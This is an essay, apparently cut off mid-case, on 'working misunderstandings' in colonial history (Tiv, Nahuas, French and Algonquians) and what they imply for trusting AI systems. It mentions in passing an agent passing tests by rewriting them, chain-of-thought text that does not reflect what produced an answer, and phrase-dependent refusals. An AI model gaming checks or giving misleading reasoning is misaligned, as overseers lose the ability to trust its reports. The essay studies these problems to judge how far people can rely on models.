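# Working misunderstandings between cultures and the interpretation of AI behaviour

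## What a working misunderstanding is

A working misunderstanding is cooperation that continues even though the parties interpret it differently and at least one of them does not know this. The anthropologist Paul Bohannan introduced the term in 1964 to describe colonial rule in Africa, and historians, sociologists and legal scholars have since used it. It also describes a risk in the use of artificial intelligence. People increasingly hand work to AI systems based on some explanation of why those systems behave as they do. That explanation may be wrong even if it fits everything a system has done so far. The practical question is when people can safely rely on it without having checked it.

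### British rule among the Tiv

The Tiv farm the land on both sides of the Benue river in central Nigeria. According to the 1952–53 census they were the fifth largest people in the country, yet traditionally they had no rulers. Two neighbouring lineages with a common ancestor made up a larger lineage, two of those made up a still larger one, and so on up to the Tiv as a whole. No group at any level had a head. British troops campaigned against the Tiv in 1900, 1901 and 1906, and civil officers followed.

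Dorward (1974), in *Ethnography and Administration*, traced the officers' view of the Tiv to models of society that had made sense in quite different circumstances. In those models, order came from chiefs. The Tiv had no chiefs, so officials assumed that they normally lived in near anarchy. In 1921 one official, H. R. Palmer, wanted to restore the authority of the neighbouring Jukun kings, whom he traced to refugees from ancient Meroe on the Nile. Palmer argued that there was no use in keeping a governing caste "unless we allow it to govern something". The Resident in charge of the Tiv province blocked the plan as not worth the effort. Officials disagreed with one another, but they kept looking for somebody to rule through.

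The Tiv had another account of the same years. They told Bohannan and the anthropologist Laura Bohannan, who worked among them around 1950, that the Europeans had never conquered them and that the Tiv had invited them in to settle disputes. Dorward suggests that an early image of the colonial officer as arbiter had passed into Tiv tradition.

Britain governed the region by indirect rule, through local authorities. According to Nyityo (2003), in *Political Centralization and Transformation of Tiv Society, 1900-1965*, the British wanted decisions made centrally but lacked the staff to carry them out, and found that Tiv society did not readily produce people who could do this for them. So they appointed district heads, choosing men who kept order and collected tax efficiently.

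*Justice and Judgment among the Tiv* (Bohannan, 1957), which drew on 26 months of fieldwork, describes how Tiv kept offering officials words for a person's standing, and officials kept taking them for titles of office. "The misunderstanding was complete," Bohannan wrote. One such word was *ortaregh*, "man of the *tar*", the *tar* being the land that a lineage occupies. It fitted almost anyone who "repaired the *tar*" by arbitrating a quarrel or performing a ceremony, and it became a post in a hierarchy only in the late 1930s. Another title, *tyo-or*, which officials often translated as "clan-head", did not occur in the early files as far as Bohannan knew. Tiv may have made it up because a reorganisation required a term. The government paid the *tyo-or* a salary, but Tiv did not regard him as the head of anything.

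Yet the arrangement worked. Each chief sat with a few lesser officials, usually four men in all. The government approved of this because it believed a chief needed a council to keep him in check, while the Tiv approved because they believed nobody should ever act alone.

The lowest courts are an even better example. Officials called them "native courts" and the Tiv called them "government courts". In MbaDuku, a district of some 10,000 people where Bohannan did most of the research, the court met in the chief's compound for three to six days about every six weeks. A person with a grievance paid two shillings and told the story. The opponent then told much the same story, except on the vital points, the judges questioned them both, and a scribe recorded the case. The British saw a court that applied "native law and custom" and had the authority to enforce its decisions. The Tiv saw a *jir*,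 their word for lineage meetings at home as well, which had to discover the right answer to a dispute, and both parties then had to concur in it. They did not think of law as a body of rules for a court to apply. A settlement that both litigants accepted would have fit either view.

The misunderstanding worked partly because the courts did something the Tiv needed. Members of distant lineages had collected their debts by armed raids until the British outlawed the raids, and the new courts took over those disputes. The lineage meetings, which Bohannan called moots, carried on almost untouched, though officials thought the courts had replaced inadequate Tiv methods of dealing with wrongdoers. The moots dealt with sickness, death and witchcraft, which the Tiv thought far more serious than anything that came before a court. Bohannan counted only one government blow against the moots, the abolition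 in 1927 of exchange marriage, in which lineages gave each other wives. Marriage disputes were also the only business over which the moots and the courts had come to compete, because Tiv had begun taking them to the courts in the hope of a quicker result.

Force explains much or all of the rest. Everyone in Tivland thought that ultimate power lay with the British, and British ideas influenced the Tiv more than Tiv ideas influenced the British. A Tiv elder who understood what an official meant by "chief" might have gone along anyway. Bohannan's remark that most Tiv were grateful for the courts also needs some care, because the colonial government helped to fund Bohannan's travel.

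In 1946 the British went further and created a king, the Tor Tiv, for the Tiv, who had no kings. Nyityo connects this concentration of power, and the harsh methods of the men who held it, with the violence that spread through Tivland soon after Nigerian independence. Party rivalry and quarrels between elders and the young also contributed, so the old confusion about chiefs is at most one of several causes.

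### Bohannan's and Sahlins's definitions

Bohannan set out the general idea in *Africa and Africans* (1964), a short book for the general public. Mörike quotes the central passage in *Working misunderstandings and notions of collaboration*. Bohannan wrote that European rulers judged the colonial situation by their own culture, and Africans judged it by their various cultures. The two assessments were complementary on some matters because of the groups' common humanity, but diverged on others because of their separate histories. Neither side "really knew the 'codes'" by which the other perceived the situation, valued it, communicated about it and acted. Bohannan added that the misunderstanding kept working only as long as the two systems stayed apart. The Tiv moots fit this condition well because Europeans took no direct part in them, so the moots gave officials little reason to doubt their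 view of what the courts had achieved.

Marshall Sahlins, another anthropologist, restated the idea in 1982 when writing about Captain Cook in Hawaii. He called it "parallel encoding", in which two cultural orders each give the same event a special meaning and value, and the two meanings happen to be congruent. This version depends less on distance between the parties than Bohannan's does. It requires an event that both sides find important and a good deal of luck, which Sahlins called "symbolic serendipity".

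Mörike holds that interaction across such systems functions largely because of the misunderstanding, and reads Bohannan as having thought the same about colonialism. The Tiv evidence plainly supports a weaker claim, that cooperation can survive a deep difference of interpretation. To support the stronger claim, one would have to show that the courts and councils would have failed if each side had understood the other, and nobody can know that with British troops in the background.

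A reviewer in The New York Review of Books in September 1964 admired Bohannan's account of tribal life but found the working misunderstanding "quite unenlightening" as a principle for explaining the colonial period. The reviewer gave no reason. One fair complaint would be that the term only describes an outcome, that two readings stayed compatible, without explaining why they did.

### Who misunderstands, who knows, and what carries it

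Later writers have partly answered this by sorting the cases. Mörike uses two dimensions. One, which she calls *locus*, is who misunderstands whom. Sometimes the people under study misunderstand each other, as the Tiv and the officials did, and sometimes the anthropologist is one of the parties. Johannes Fabian interviewed a man who spoke of a *muzungu* who had joined a religious movement in Zimbabwe. Fabian took the Swahili word to mean a white man. Years later he realised that the convert was Benetta Jules-Rosette, an African-American woman who was also an anthropologist. The speaker had used *muzungu* to mean a non-African, but the misunderstanding had not disturbed the interview.

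The other dimension, *modus*, is whether anyone keeps the misunderstanding going on purpose. Mörike takes an example from a study of two ayahuasca shamans in Iquitos, Peru. One had travelled to Europe, often dealt with foreign visitors, and could behave as they expected a shaman to. The other could not, and failed to attract Western clients.

The two dimensions give four categories, which the literature covers unevenly. Mörike found hardly any accounts of anthropologists who knowingly kept up a misunderstanding with the people they studied, and she set out to fill that gap with her own fieldwork in a Mumbai office. She found no accounts of the reverse case, in which the people under study play along with the anthropologist's mistake. She notes that this case would be difficult to uncover, so the lack of accounts is weak evidence that it is rare.

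 The person who would have to report it is the one who has not noticed.

Guido Sprenger, writing in the same journal volume, distinguishes structured from unstructured misunderstandings. In a structured misunderstanding, both parties use the same word or set of words, and their meanings partly coincide. "Chief" and "court" were such words in Tivland. An unstructured misunderstanding has no shared vocabulary and depends on luck to keep working, as in Sahlins's Hawaiian case. A shared word probably makes the arrangement last longer, since the parties can keep talking. It also makes the mismatch harder to notice, because each hears the other using the right term.

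### Ignorance, open disagreement and deception

Mörike distinguishes misunderstanding from not understanding. Someone who misunderstands has reached an interpretation and acts on it. Bohannan was invited to attend Tiv court sessions in 1949 but soon stopped going until later in the fieldwork, when a better grasp of the language and culture would make them intelligible. Bohannan did not understand the sessions but knew this, and so did not form a false picture of the courts.

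In an open agreement to differ, both parties know their interpretations differ and cooperate anyway. For example, two congregations that share a building and know each other's doctrines have no misunderstanding to discover.

Deception is harder to distinguish from a working misunderstanding. Jennifer Cole, who studied Malagasy women married to French men, describes a wife who told her husband that the Malagasy *rahavavy* meant the same as the French *sœur*, "sister". She knew that *rahavavy* covered a wider range of kin, and she used the difference to bring in a relative he would not have counted as a sister. She misled him about the words, but the woman was her sister by Malagasy reckoning. Passing off a stranger as her *rahavavy* would have been plain deception, because there would have been no second interpretation that anyone could sincerely hold. Cole's case is borderline, but it still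 counts as a working misunderstanding here because the definition requires only that one party be unaware.

### The interpretive gap with AI

A language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Many models write out steps before they answer, and researchers call that text a chain of thought. An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a programmer's command line, to take a series of actions with little supervision, using the result of each action to choose the next. An evaluation is a test that a developer or an outside group runs to find out what a model can do or how it tends to behave, often in a simulated setting.

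The interpretive gap is the difference between what one party takes the other's behaviour to mean and what produces it. There was such a gap when an official watched Tiv litigants accept a settlement and mistook this for obedience to a chief.

Misunderstandings between people and AI models go both ways. On the human side, a user may read a chain of thought as the reasoning that led to an answer, when something else in the input determined it. A tester may see a model refuse a dangerous request and conclude that it will refuse all such requests, when the refusal depended on a particular phrase.

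Models also have to interpret instructions and circumstances. Written instructions seldom specify everything the writer wanted. An agent told to make a program pass its tests can repair the program or rewrite the tests, and both fit the wording. An agent can also misread its circumstances, for instance by treating a live computer network as a simulation. We can speak of interpretation here when a model's behaviour fits one reading of the instruction or the setting and the person in charge had another in mind, whether or not the model understands anything as a person does.

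Most misunderstandings of this kind would be structured ones in Sprenger's sense, since people and language models share a vocabulary from the first exchange. Bohannan called language almost the only key to a people's own scheme for interpreting their institutions, and found out through learning Tiv what *ortaregh* had meant before officials made it a title. That remedy isn't available to a person reading a model's English, who already knows the language and will have to look elsewhere for evidence of what produced the words.

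## Why successful cooperation does not prove understanding

Two different accounts of a party's behaviour can lead to the same expectations, and then each success supports both of them. So a person who can't tell what produced a model's words would be wrong to infer, from months of good answers, that their idea of how it works must be roughly right. British officials could have made the same mistake about the Tiv courts.

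### Quine and the rabbit

In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine imagined a linguist studying a language with no dictionary, interpreter or known relatives. A rabbit runs past and somebody says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess, then says "Gavagai?" on various occasions to see when people agree. Suppose they agree exactly when a rabbit is present. The linguist has learned when people accept the sentence, but the word might still refer to rabbits, to brief stages in a rabbit's life, or to parts still attached to a rabbit, because anyone who sees one of these also sees the others.

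Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage of a rabbit and a part of one. To ask whether this gavagai is the same one as that, the linguist needs the local words for "same" and "one", and translating those takes more guesses, which Quine called analytical hypotheses. A linguist who takes "gavagai" to mean a rabbit stage can adjust these guesses to fit, by translating a phrase as "is a stage of the same animal as" where a colleague translates it as "is the same as". According to the encyclopedia entry *Quine Willard van Orman 1908*, Quine thought that many sets of analytical hypotheses would fit everything the speakers were disposed to say and yet give incompatible translations of countless sentences.

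Quine held that there is no fact of the matter about which translation is right, as *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* explains. This is a claim about meaning, and it is stronger than saying that evidence is scarce. Dolan (1967) objected that Quine's criteria for judging a translation leave out much of the relevant evidence, and that his conclusion therefore does not follow.

In Quine's example, two translations fit everything the speaker would ever say or do, so a trader who only has to deal with the speaker loses nothing by picking either. The danger comes from interpretations that have matched so far but will differ later. The overlap between two interpretations is the range of situations in which they predict the same action, and a divergent case is a situation in which they don't. Quine's translations overlap completely. The British and Tiv views of the courts overlapped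 whenever both litigants accepted the settlement, and a litigant's refusal would have been a divergent case.

### Davidson's principle of charity

Donald Davidson, who had been Quine's student, took up the problem in "Radical Interpretation" (1973). People accept a sentence partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe, and an interpreter starts out knowing neither. In one of Davidson's examples, Kurt holds "Es regnet" true at noon on a Saturday while it is raining nearby. The sentence probably means that it is raining if Kurt is generally right about the weather, but it could mean almost anything if he is wrong as often as right.

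Davidson's solution was to assume that speakers are mostly right and consistent, and then to work out what their words must mean. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity. Davidson considered it necessary because if we could not interpret a creature's beliefs as mostly true and consistent, we would have no reason to think that it had beliefs or was saying anything.

The assumption gives the interpreter a starting point and makes mistakes visible. Once most of Kurt's remarks about the weather make sense, an "Es regnet" on a dry day stands out as an error or a joke. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* notes that rival interpretations remain possible on Davidson's version too, with no objective criterion for choosing between them.

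Charity can also mislead, because interpreters have to judge what is right and rational by their own standards. Each side found the Tiv councils sensible for its own reasons, for example, so neither had much cause to ask what the other's were.

Charitable interpretation has less support when applied to a language model. Kurt can see the same rain as the interpreter, and he gets wet if he wrongly believes it is dry. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how developers adjust a model towards responses that people rank highly. Its answers will therefore tend to look reasonable even when a reader's explanation of them is mistaken. Millière and Buckner warn that a model can be right for the wrong reasons, perhaps because the test questions were in its training data or because a superficial pattern happened to match the correct answers. They don't recommend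 assuming that the model lacks the ability either, since it can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability in question.

### Dennett's case for prediction

The argument so far assumes that there is something behind the behaviour for the interpreter to get wrong, and Daniel Dennett's work gives the best reason to doubt this. His strategy, the intentional stance, which DeVita quotes at length in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, is to treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in *AI Wellbeing*, 2025). On this view, an interpreter who predicts well has understood all there is to understand.

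There are good reasons to think an account of an AI model need only predict its behaviour well. We rely on friends and pharmacists without inspecting their beliefs or brains. Anyone who demands more than good prediction should be able to say what is missing, and why we do without it everywhere else.

DeVita replies that a coherent story can predict behaviour and still be false. One could explain a robot vacuum cleaner's behaviour by saying that it wants to survey the flat for dust, but that isn't what is happening inside it. I doubt this would have troubled Dennett much, because someone who thought the machine wanted a clean floor would expect it to deal with dirt its sensors can't detect, and would soon make a wrong prediction.

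The range of cases in which an interpretation must predict well matters more. A definition by the philosopher David Chalmers, which DeVita also quotes, requires the interpretation to help predict further behaviour "in a wide range of cases". This standard is much stricter than a good record, which covers only the situations that have come up. An official whose view of the Tiv courts had held up through twenty years of accepted settlements had not yet met it. Dennett's followers and critics can therefore largely agree on the practical question, since both should want to know how varied the situations were in which the interpretation succeeded.

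### Do language models have beliefs?

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply this way of thinking to language models in "What Does ChatGPT Want?" (2025). They start from interpretationism, the family of views that includes Davidson's and Dennett's. By their definition, as quoted in Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when we can predict its actions "sufficiently well" from the hypothesis that it is rational and has them.

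Goldstein and Lederman attribute beliefs and desires to an instance, meaning the model as it runs in one conversation, and deny that the underlying model has a psychology of its own. They give three reasons in a later essay, *Claude's Right to Die?* (2025): instances in separate conversations do not share information, they can compete ruthlessly with each other in experiments, and with different prompts one can act like a thoughtful research assistant and another like a political zealot. If this is correct, a user who has had 300 good conversations has dealt with 300 agents with similar minds, and the next conversation will be with a new agent.

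Millière and Buckner report Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's argument that models have beliefs and intentions, because we already describe models as answering questions, we are entitled to take this literally, and nobody can answer a question without beliefs and intentions. Stone's *Why ChatGPT Doesn't Think* summarises Vincent Zhang and Daniel Stoljar's opposing argument that thinking requires a rational response to evidence, which ChatGPT lacks. Chalmers avoids the dispute with the term "quasi-belief", for a state that makes sense of behaviour as a belief would, whether or not it is a real belief. A person deciding whether to rely on a model needs only the quasi-belief, provided that it predicts the model's behaviour.

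How well Dennett's approach applies to language models is partly an empirical matter. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) accepts the approach but finds it harder to apply to language models than to people or animals, because a change of context easily alters what a model seems to believe, and a model readily treats a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

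Smolin and Wilder tested this by giving models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment would score higher. For every case they asked 16 questions, some about probabilities and others about decisions or bets. They then used some of a model's answers to estimate its degree of belief as a single number, and used that number to predict its other answers.

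For highly capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. They were much less accurate for less capable models. For the best models, the method also worked on types of question and whole subject areas that the researchers had left out when fitting it. Success on these new cases supports interpretationism. But every case involved one unknown with two possible answers, which is a small part of what people use models for, and 500 cases per area are too few to reveal a divergence that occurs once in a thousand.

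Dolan's objection to Quine is a reason to look for evidence other than speech, and researchers can examine a model's internal activity, which no linguist can do with a villager. They often train a probe, a small program that reads this activity and predicts some feature of the text, such as whether a statement is true. Probes raise the same difficulty. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann in which probes trained to detect truth did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. The probes had apparently learned something that accompanied truth but diverged from it under negation, perhaps being a simple positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia. Friedman and Duede (2026) write in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that later probes have overcome many of these problems, but they point out that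 "true" and "widely believed by experts" could still fit most of the same examples.

Friedman and Duede also ask how one would tell whether a model believes something or only accepts it, meaning that it treats it as good enough to act on. Both states would guide its answers in much the same way, but acceptance varies with what is at stake, while belief should change only in response to evidence. To tell them apart, a tester would have to raise the stakes, keep the evidence the same and see whether the answer changes, because more observations at the same stakes would not distinguish them.

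### What a good record is worth

Suppose a firm lets an AI agent pay its invoices. The manager thinks the agent checks each invoice against an order, but it actually pays any invoice from a supplier it has paid before, which includes all the firm's suppliers. The two rules give different results only when a supplier bills for something nobody ordered, which happens with 1 invoice in 1,000.

The chance that 300 invoices include no divergent case is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%, so a manager who is wrong about the agent will probably still see a perfect record.

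That record should hardly change the manager's mind. A perfect record would be certain if the manager's view were right and 74% likely if the rival view were. Someone who began by thinking the two views equally probable should now give the manager's view a probability of 1/(1 + 0.74), or about 57%. The manager would learn far more from a single fake invoice from a familiar supplier with no order behind it. Paying it would rule out the manager's view, while refusing it would rule out the rival view, provided the agent treats a test invoice like a real one.

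The manager may have no rival view in mind and just want to know how often the agent could be failing. If it fails at rate *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* invoices is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no failures in 300 invoices, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, ten times the true rate in the example. Lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 invoices without a failure.

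Even this assumes that the manager notices every failure. If the manager notices only one wrong payment in ten, the same clean record is compatible with a failure rate of about 10%.

The rule also assumes that conditions stay the same. Suppose a supplier discovers that the agent pays for goods nobody ordered, and soon 1 invoice in 5 is for such goods. Ten invoices in a row will then pass without trouble only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), though the agent works exactly as before. The 300 good payments before this were evidence of how seldom the firm's ordinary business produced a case in which the two interpretations differed. Bohannan's condition that the two systems stay apart makes sense because separation keeps such cases rare.

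How much the manager's mistake matters depends on the expected loss per invoice, which is the rate of divergent cases multiplied by the average cost of one. If a wrong payment costs £2,000, the mistake costs £2 per invoice at the original rate and £400 at the new one. At £2, investigating the mistake may cost more than leaving it uncorrected. But if a wrong payment costs £2 million, the expected loss is £2,000 per invoice even at the original rate, and the manager would still have a 74% chance of seeing nothing wrong in the first 300. Managers tend to notice divergent cases quickly when they are frequent, but when they are rare, a manager may raise the agent's spending limit before seeing one.

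## Historical cases that lasted for decades or longer

People have relied on mistaken interpretations of each other for decades or longer. Nahuas and Spaniards in central Mexico did so for more than two centuries, and the French and their Native allies around the Great Lakes did so for about a hundred years. The lords of a small Japanese island kept Korea and Japan on good terms for some thirty years by tampering with the letters the two countries exchanged.

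### Nahuas and Spaniards in central Mexico

The Nahuas, whom English speakers often call Aztecs, were the most numerous people in central Mexico when the Spaniards arrived in 1519. They lived in many small states, each called an *altepetl*. The historian James Lockhart's *Los nahuas después de la conquista según las fuentes en náhuatl* uses wills, petitions and council records that Nahuas wrote in their own language to reconstruct how an altepetl worked. Each altepetl had a territory, a hereditary ruler and a tradition of being a distinct people. It was divided into parts called *calpolli*, often two, four or eight of them. Each calpolli had its own land and its own lord, and in principle none ranked above the others. They took turns, in a fixed order, supplying what the whole state needed.

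Spaniards expected a head town to govern the villages around it. The ruler's house, the main temple and the market often stood close together, so the Spaniards took the cluster of houses around them for a head town and everything else for its subject villages. Nahuatl had no word for such a town. The cluster had no legal identity, and different calpolli owned different parts of it. Lockhart concludes that the Spaniards never fully understood this. Modern historians who worked from Spanish documents repeated the mistake.

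Lockhart called the general pattern "double mistaken identity". Each side assumes that an institution is one it already knows and "hardly takes cognizance of the other side's interpretation" (quoted in Cortinez 1992, a review of Lockhart's main book, *The Nahuas After the Conquest*).

Spaniards introduced the municipal council in Nahua towns from the 1540s, and the two peoples understood it differently. A council in Spain had two *alcaldes*, who acted as judges, and a larger number of *regidores*, or councillors. Each man represented his own family and its dependants, and nobody took much care to spread the seats across districts. In a Nahua council each man represented his *calpolli*, one of the parts that made up the town. The parts either took turns holding the office of alcalde or, more often as time went on, added alcaldes until every major part had one. Nahuas also ranked alcaldes above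 regidores, while Spaniards gave more prestige to the regidor, who served longer. A visiting Spanish official would still have found a council with the right titles, and it delivered tribute and labour.

The Spanish view did cause trouble early on in Tlaxcala, a large state made up of four altepetl. According to Lockhart (1992), in *Complex Municipalities*, Spaniards apparently designed its first council without knowing how complex the place was, and the four parts quarrelled. A reorganisation in 1545 gave each part one alcalde, three regidores and a permanent seat for its ruler, and the governorship rotated among them. The Tlaxcalans also divided the city's money into four separately managed funds, kept in a single chest, and sent a delegation of four to Spain in 1562. The reorganisation was an early repair, a change that lets cooperation continue after a misunderstanding has come to light.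 It gave the four parts what they wanted, and Spaniards could still think of the result as a town council.

The town of Tulancingo had two halves, Tlatocan and Tlaixpan, each with its own governor and council. In 1582 the Franciscan church there needed a bell, and the halves agreed to split the cost. Only officials from Tlatocan went to borrow the 100 pesos from a local Spaniard. Tlatocan later paid back its 50 pesos, but Tlaixpan did not pay its share. After two and a half years the lender sued Tlatocan for the rest, and the Spanish district magistrate jailed several of its officials. Tlaixpan immediately admitted that it owed the money. The magistrate then jailed some Tlaixpan officials too, without releasing the first group.

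Spanish clerks often wrote of "the governor of Tulancingo" as if there were only one. Lockhart thinks the magistrate may have felt that the two halves were really one town, or may have held Tlatocan responsible as the senior half. On the first explanation, the unpaid debt was a divergent case. Whether Tulancingo was one town or two had not mattered to its creditors as long as both halves paid. The mistake put a few people in jail over 50 pesos but did not threaten Spanish rule or the councils. By the middle of the next century the town had a single governor.

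Spaniards and Nahuas also had different ideas of what a witness was for. In Spanish practice, three men witnessed a document to confirm that it was genuine. According to the review *James Lockhart Double Mistaken Identity Some Nahua Concepts* (2022), Lockhart found that Nahuas readily adopted the procedure but liked to have more witnesses, including women, and that by attending, the witnesses also agreed that the transaction was just. The will in Wired Humanities' *Cuernavaca, 1559* partly supports this. In it, don Toribio Cortés names ten witnesses, some of them "noble elders", though all are men. A Spanish judge would have seen more than the three witnesses he needed and had no reason to ask why there were extra.

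Lockhart's *Postconquest Nahua Society and Concepts Viewed Through Nahuatl Writings* retells the story of a land grant that a notary in the small settlement of San Miguel Tocuillan happened to record. A woman named Ana wanted a plot for a house. Her brother, who sat on the council, went to fetch the other members while she made tortillas and pulque, an alcoholic drink. They ate and talked, Ana made her request very humbly, and the councillors measured out the plot she had chosen. Each gave a little speech, and then they all embraced. Spanish legal formulas had no place for the meal, but for Nahuas the grant could not be legitimate without it.

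No go-between managed the arrangement. Lockhart describes a truce of which both sides were only partly conscious, with each content to think that its own interpretation prevailed. Nahuas accepted new forms in order to keep their own ways, and Spaniards generally took a new title as proof of real change. Spaniards also saw little of what happened inside the towns, which helped the arrangement last. Terraciano and Restall (1992), in *Indigenous Writing and Literacy in Colonial Mexico*, report that by 1570 at the latest every altepetl had its own notary, who came from the local elite and wrote mostly for local readers. A Spaniard who studied those records could have worked out how the councils chose their members, but had little reason to as long as the tribute came in.

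The Nahuatl records make it less likely that the Nahuas were simply humouring their Spanish conquerors, as the Tiv may have humoured British officials. In papers that Nahuas wrote for each other, they treated the council and the patron saint as their own, and Ana promised to burn candles and incense for San Miguel because her house would stand on his land.

The two societies also had to be similar enough for each to recognise something in the other. Both already had towns, taxes, nobles, courts and written records, so the misunderstanding was not very large, which is partly why it lasted. Lockhart notes that Spanish officials failed when they tried to set up the same institutions among peoples who had nothing like an altepetl.

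The misunderstanding ended slowly, as contact grew. In the first decades, a single Spaniard received the tribute and labour of a whole altepetl, whose own officials organised the work gangs. By about 1650, Spaniards had settled throughout the countryside, and enough Nahuas spoke Spanish to hire themselves out individually for wages. From about 1770, officials pressed Nahuas to write their legal documents in Spanish. Similar orders in the sixteenth century had achieved nothing, but Terraciano and Restall point out that by this time many communities could comply.

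The Nahuas and the Spanish seem never to have reached what the sociologist Isaac Reed calls the point of unravelling, when one party discovers that the other understood the arrangement differently. By the late seventeenth century, some Nahuas could no longer have discovered the difference. Towns that wrote histories to defend their land sometimes dated the Spanish-style council to their own founding, centuries before any Spaniard arrived.

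### The French and the Algonquian peoples of the Great Lakes

In the mid-seventeenth century, epidemics and war with the Iroquois drove many Native people west into the country around the upper Great Lakes, which the French called the *pays d'en haut*, or upper country. The historian Richard White called the world that developed there "the middle ground" in his 1991 book of that name. Its Native members were mostly Algonquian, a family of related peoples that includes the Ojibwe and the Ottawa. According to Jennings's (1992) review of the book, Native people wanted French goods but would trade only with a diplomatic partner, while the French wanted furs and made peace between hostile peoples so that hunting could continue.

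Each side tried to persuade the other by appealing to what it took the other's values to be, and often got them wrong. White argues that this mattered less than one would expect, because people built new customs on the mistakes. White wrote in the book that "any congruence, no matter how tenuous, can be put to work", and returned to the passage in *Creative Misunderstandings and New Understandings* (2006).

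The word "father" was the most important of these congruences. The allies called the French governor Onontio and addressed him as their father, and he called them his children. French officials thought of a father as someone children had to obey, whereas an Algonquian father protected his children and was generous to them but could not order them about. When the governor handed out presents and settled a quarrel between two villages, he was a good father by either standard. The two standards conflicted when he gave an order his allies disliked. By the middle of the eighteenth century, in White's words, quoted by Jennings, Wyandot chiefs "denounced the French for the endless wars they demanded of their allies".

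The two sides also disagreed about what should follow a killing. French law required the authorities to find the killer and usually to execute him. Algonquians took revenge if the killer was an enemy, but if he belonged to an allied people, his relatives were supposed to "cover" the dead with gifts or "raise" them by handing over a captive to take the victim's place. To Algonquians, executing an ally's relative meant treating the ally as an enemy.

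In 1683 a group of Native men killed two French traders on Lake Superior. Daniel Greysolon Dulhut, a French officer, arrested a Menominee man, along with an Ojibwe leader named Achiganaga and several of his sons. Dulhut wanted a trial and called the elders of the allied peoples to Michilimackinac, where Lake Huron meets Lake Michigan, to take part. The elders listened to the confessions but would not pass sentence, and offered the customary compensation instead. Dulhut had two men shot, the Menominee and one of Achiganaga's sons, because two Frenchmen had died.

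Neither tradition would have produced this result, since French law had no rule that the number of executions should match the number of victims, and Algonquian custom did not call for executing allies. Afterwards the Ottawa gave presents to cover the two dead men, and Dulhut gave some to Achiganaga. In later cases the French and their allies settled on a better procedure. The killer's people would hand him over, which satisfied the French demand for surrender, and the governor would then pardon him, as a kind father should. This turned a divergent case into a ritual in which each side knew what the other would do next, even though they still disagreed about what justice was.

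Much of this depended on the large gifts the French gave to chiefs who were willing to act as go-betweens. According to Jennings, White stressed that these were not bribes in the ordinary sense, because the chiefs promptly passed them on to their followers. A chief with nothing to give away had little influence and would have been of little use to the French.

White gives three conditions for a middle ground to last: power is roughly balanced, the two sides need each other or want what the other has, and neither can muster enough force to make the other change. Force could still play a part, as it did at Michilimackinac, but mediation was the critical element. In *What Is the Middle Ground, Anyway?*, Deloria (2006) doubts that the idea applies widely, because it requires a rough balance of power and most encounters between peoples have been far less equal.

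White also describes an attempt to build the same thing elsewhere. In 1723 Étienne de Bourgmont, a former commander at Detroit who had deserted and then regained official favour, went west of the Missouri River to make alliances. He knew the region well, had a son with a Missouri woman, and used the familiar forms, including councils, ceremonial pipes and the language of fathers and children. He arranged a peace on the Great Plains, but it collapsed when he returned to France. The region had no missions, garrisons or licensed traders, and no Frenchman stayed behind to bring gifts and settle quarrels. I think this is the best evidence in White's account that shared words and ceremonies weren't enough, although a single peace among peoples with old hostilities could have failed for other reasons.

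Britain took over the French posts in 1760. Its commander in North America, Jeffery Amherst, thought of presents as payment for good behaviour and saw no reason to continue them after winning the war. In 1761 and 1762 he cut them sharply and restricted the supply of gunpowder, which Native hunters needed to feed their families. Officials who knew the region warned him against these measures. The people of the upper country had lost a father who gave them presents, and the British who replaced him behaved like enemies. In May 1763 the Ottawa leader Pontiac besieged Detroit, and within weeks Native forces had captured eight British forts.

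The war had other causes besides the policy on gifts. Settlers were taking land, a Delaware prophet named Neolin was urging people to give up European ways, and France had signed away land that the inhabitants did not think France owned. Still, the British seem to have learned the lesson about gifts. They recalled Amherst, brought back the presents and took up something like the French role. White ends his account in 1815. By then Britain and the United States had made peace, the allies could no longer play one power off against another, and the Americans had enough soldiers and settlers to get their way by force.

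Some historians think White overstated the importance of the French. Isaac summarises several of their objections in *Historia Nostra*. White believed that communities shattered by the Iroquois wars could rebuild only with French support. Isaac credits Heidi Bohaker, who studied Anishinaabe kinship networks, with disproving this. Michael McDonnell, who has written about the Ottawa of Michilimackinac, argues that histories written from Native country looking east increasingly suggest that White was "simply wrong". Kathleen DuVal adds that only fairly weak peoples wanted the compromises of a middle ground, since strong ones could insist on their own terms.

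These objections weaken the case that the misunderstanding did much to hold the region together. If kinship among Native peoples did that, then French officials could be wrong about fatherhood for a century because little depended on their being right. Jennings makes the opposite complaint, that White sometimes gave Native villagers too much power. If villagers had determined events, Jennings argues, the Midwest would still be tribal. That is a fair point about the eventual outcome, but it applies less to the period before 1760, when France had few people in the region and could seldom compel anyone there.

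### Tsushima between Korea and Japan

Tsushima is an island in the strait between Korea and Japan. It has little farmland, and its lords, the Sō family, depended on trade with Korea. That trade stopped when Toyotomi Hideyoshi, the ruler of Japan, invaded Korea in 1592 and again in 1597, after peace talks in 1593–96 failed. Hideyoshi died in 1598 and the troops went home. The next year the Sō began trying to restore relations. They were brokers, go-betweens who carry messages between parties and can shape what each believes.

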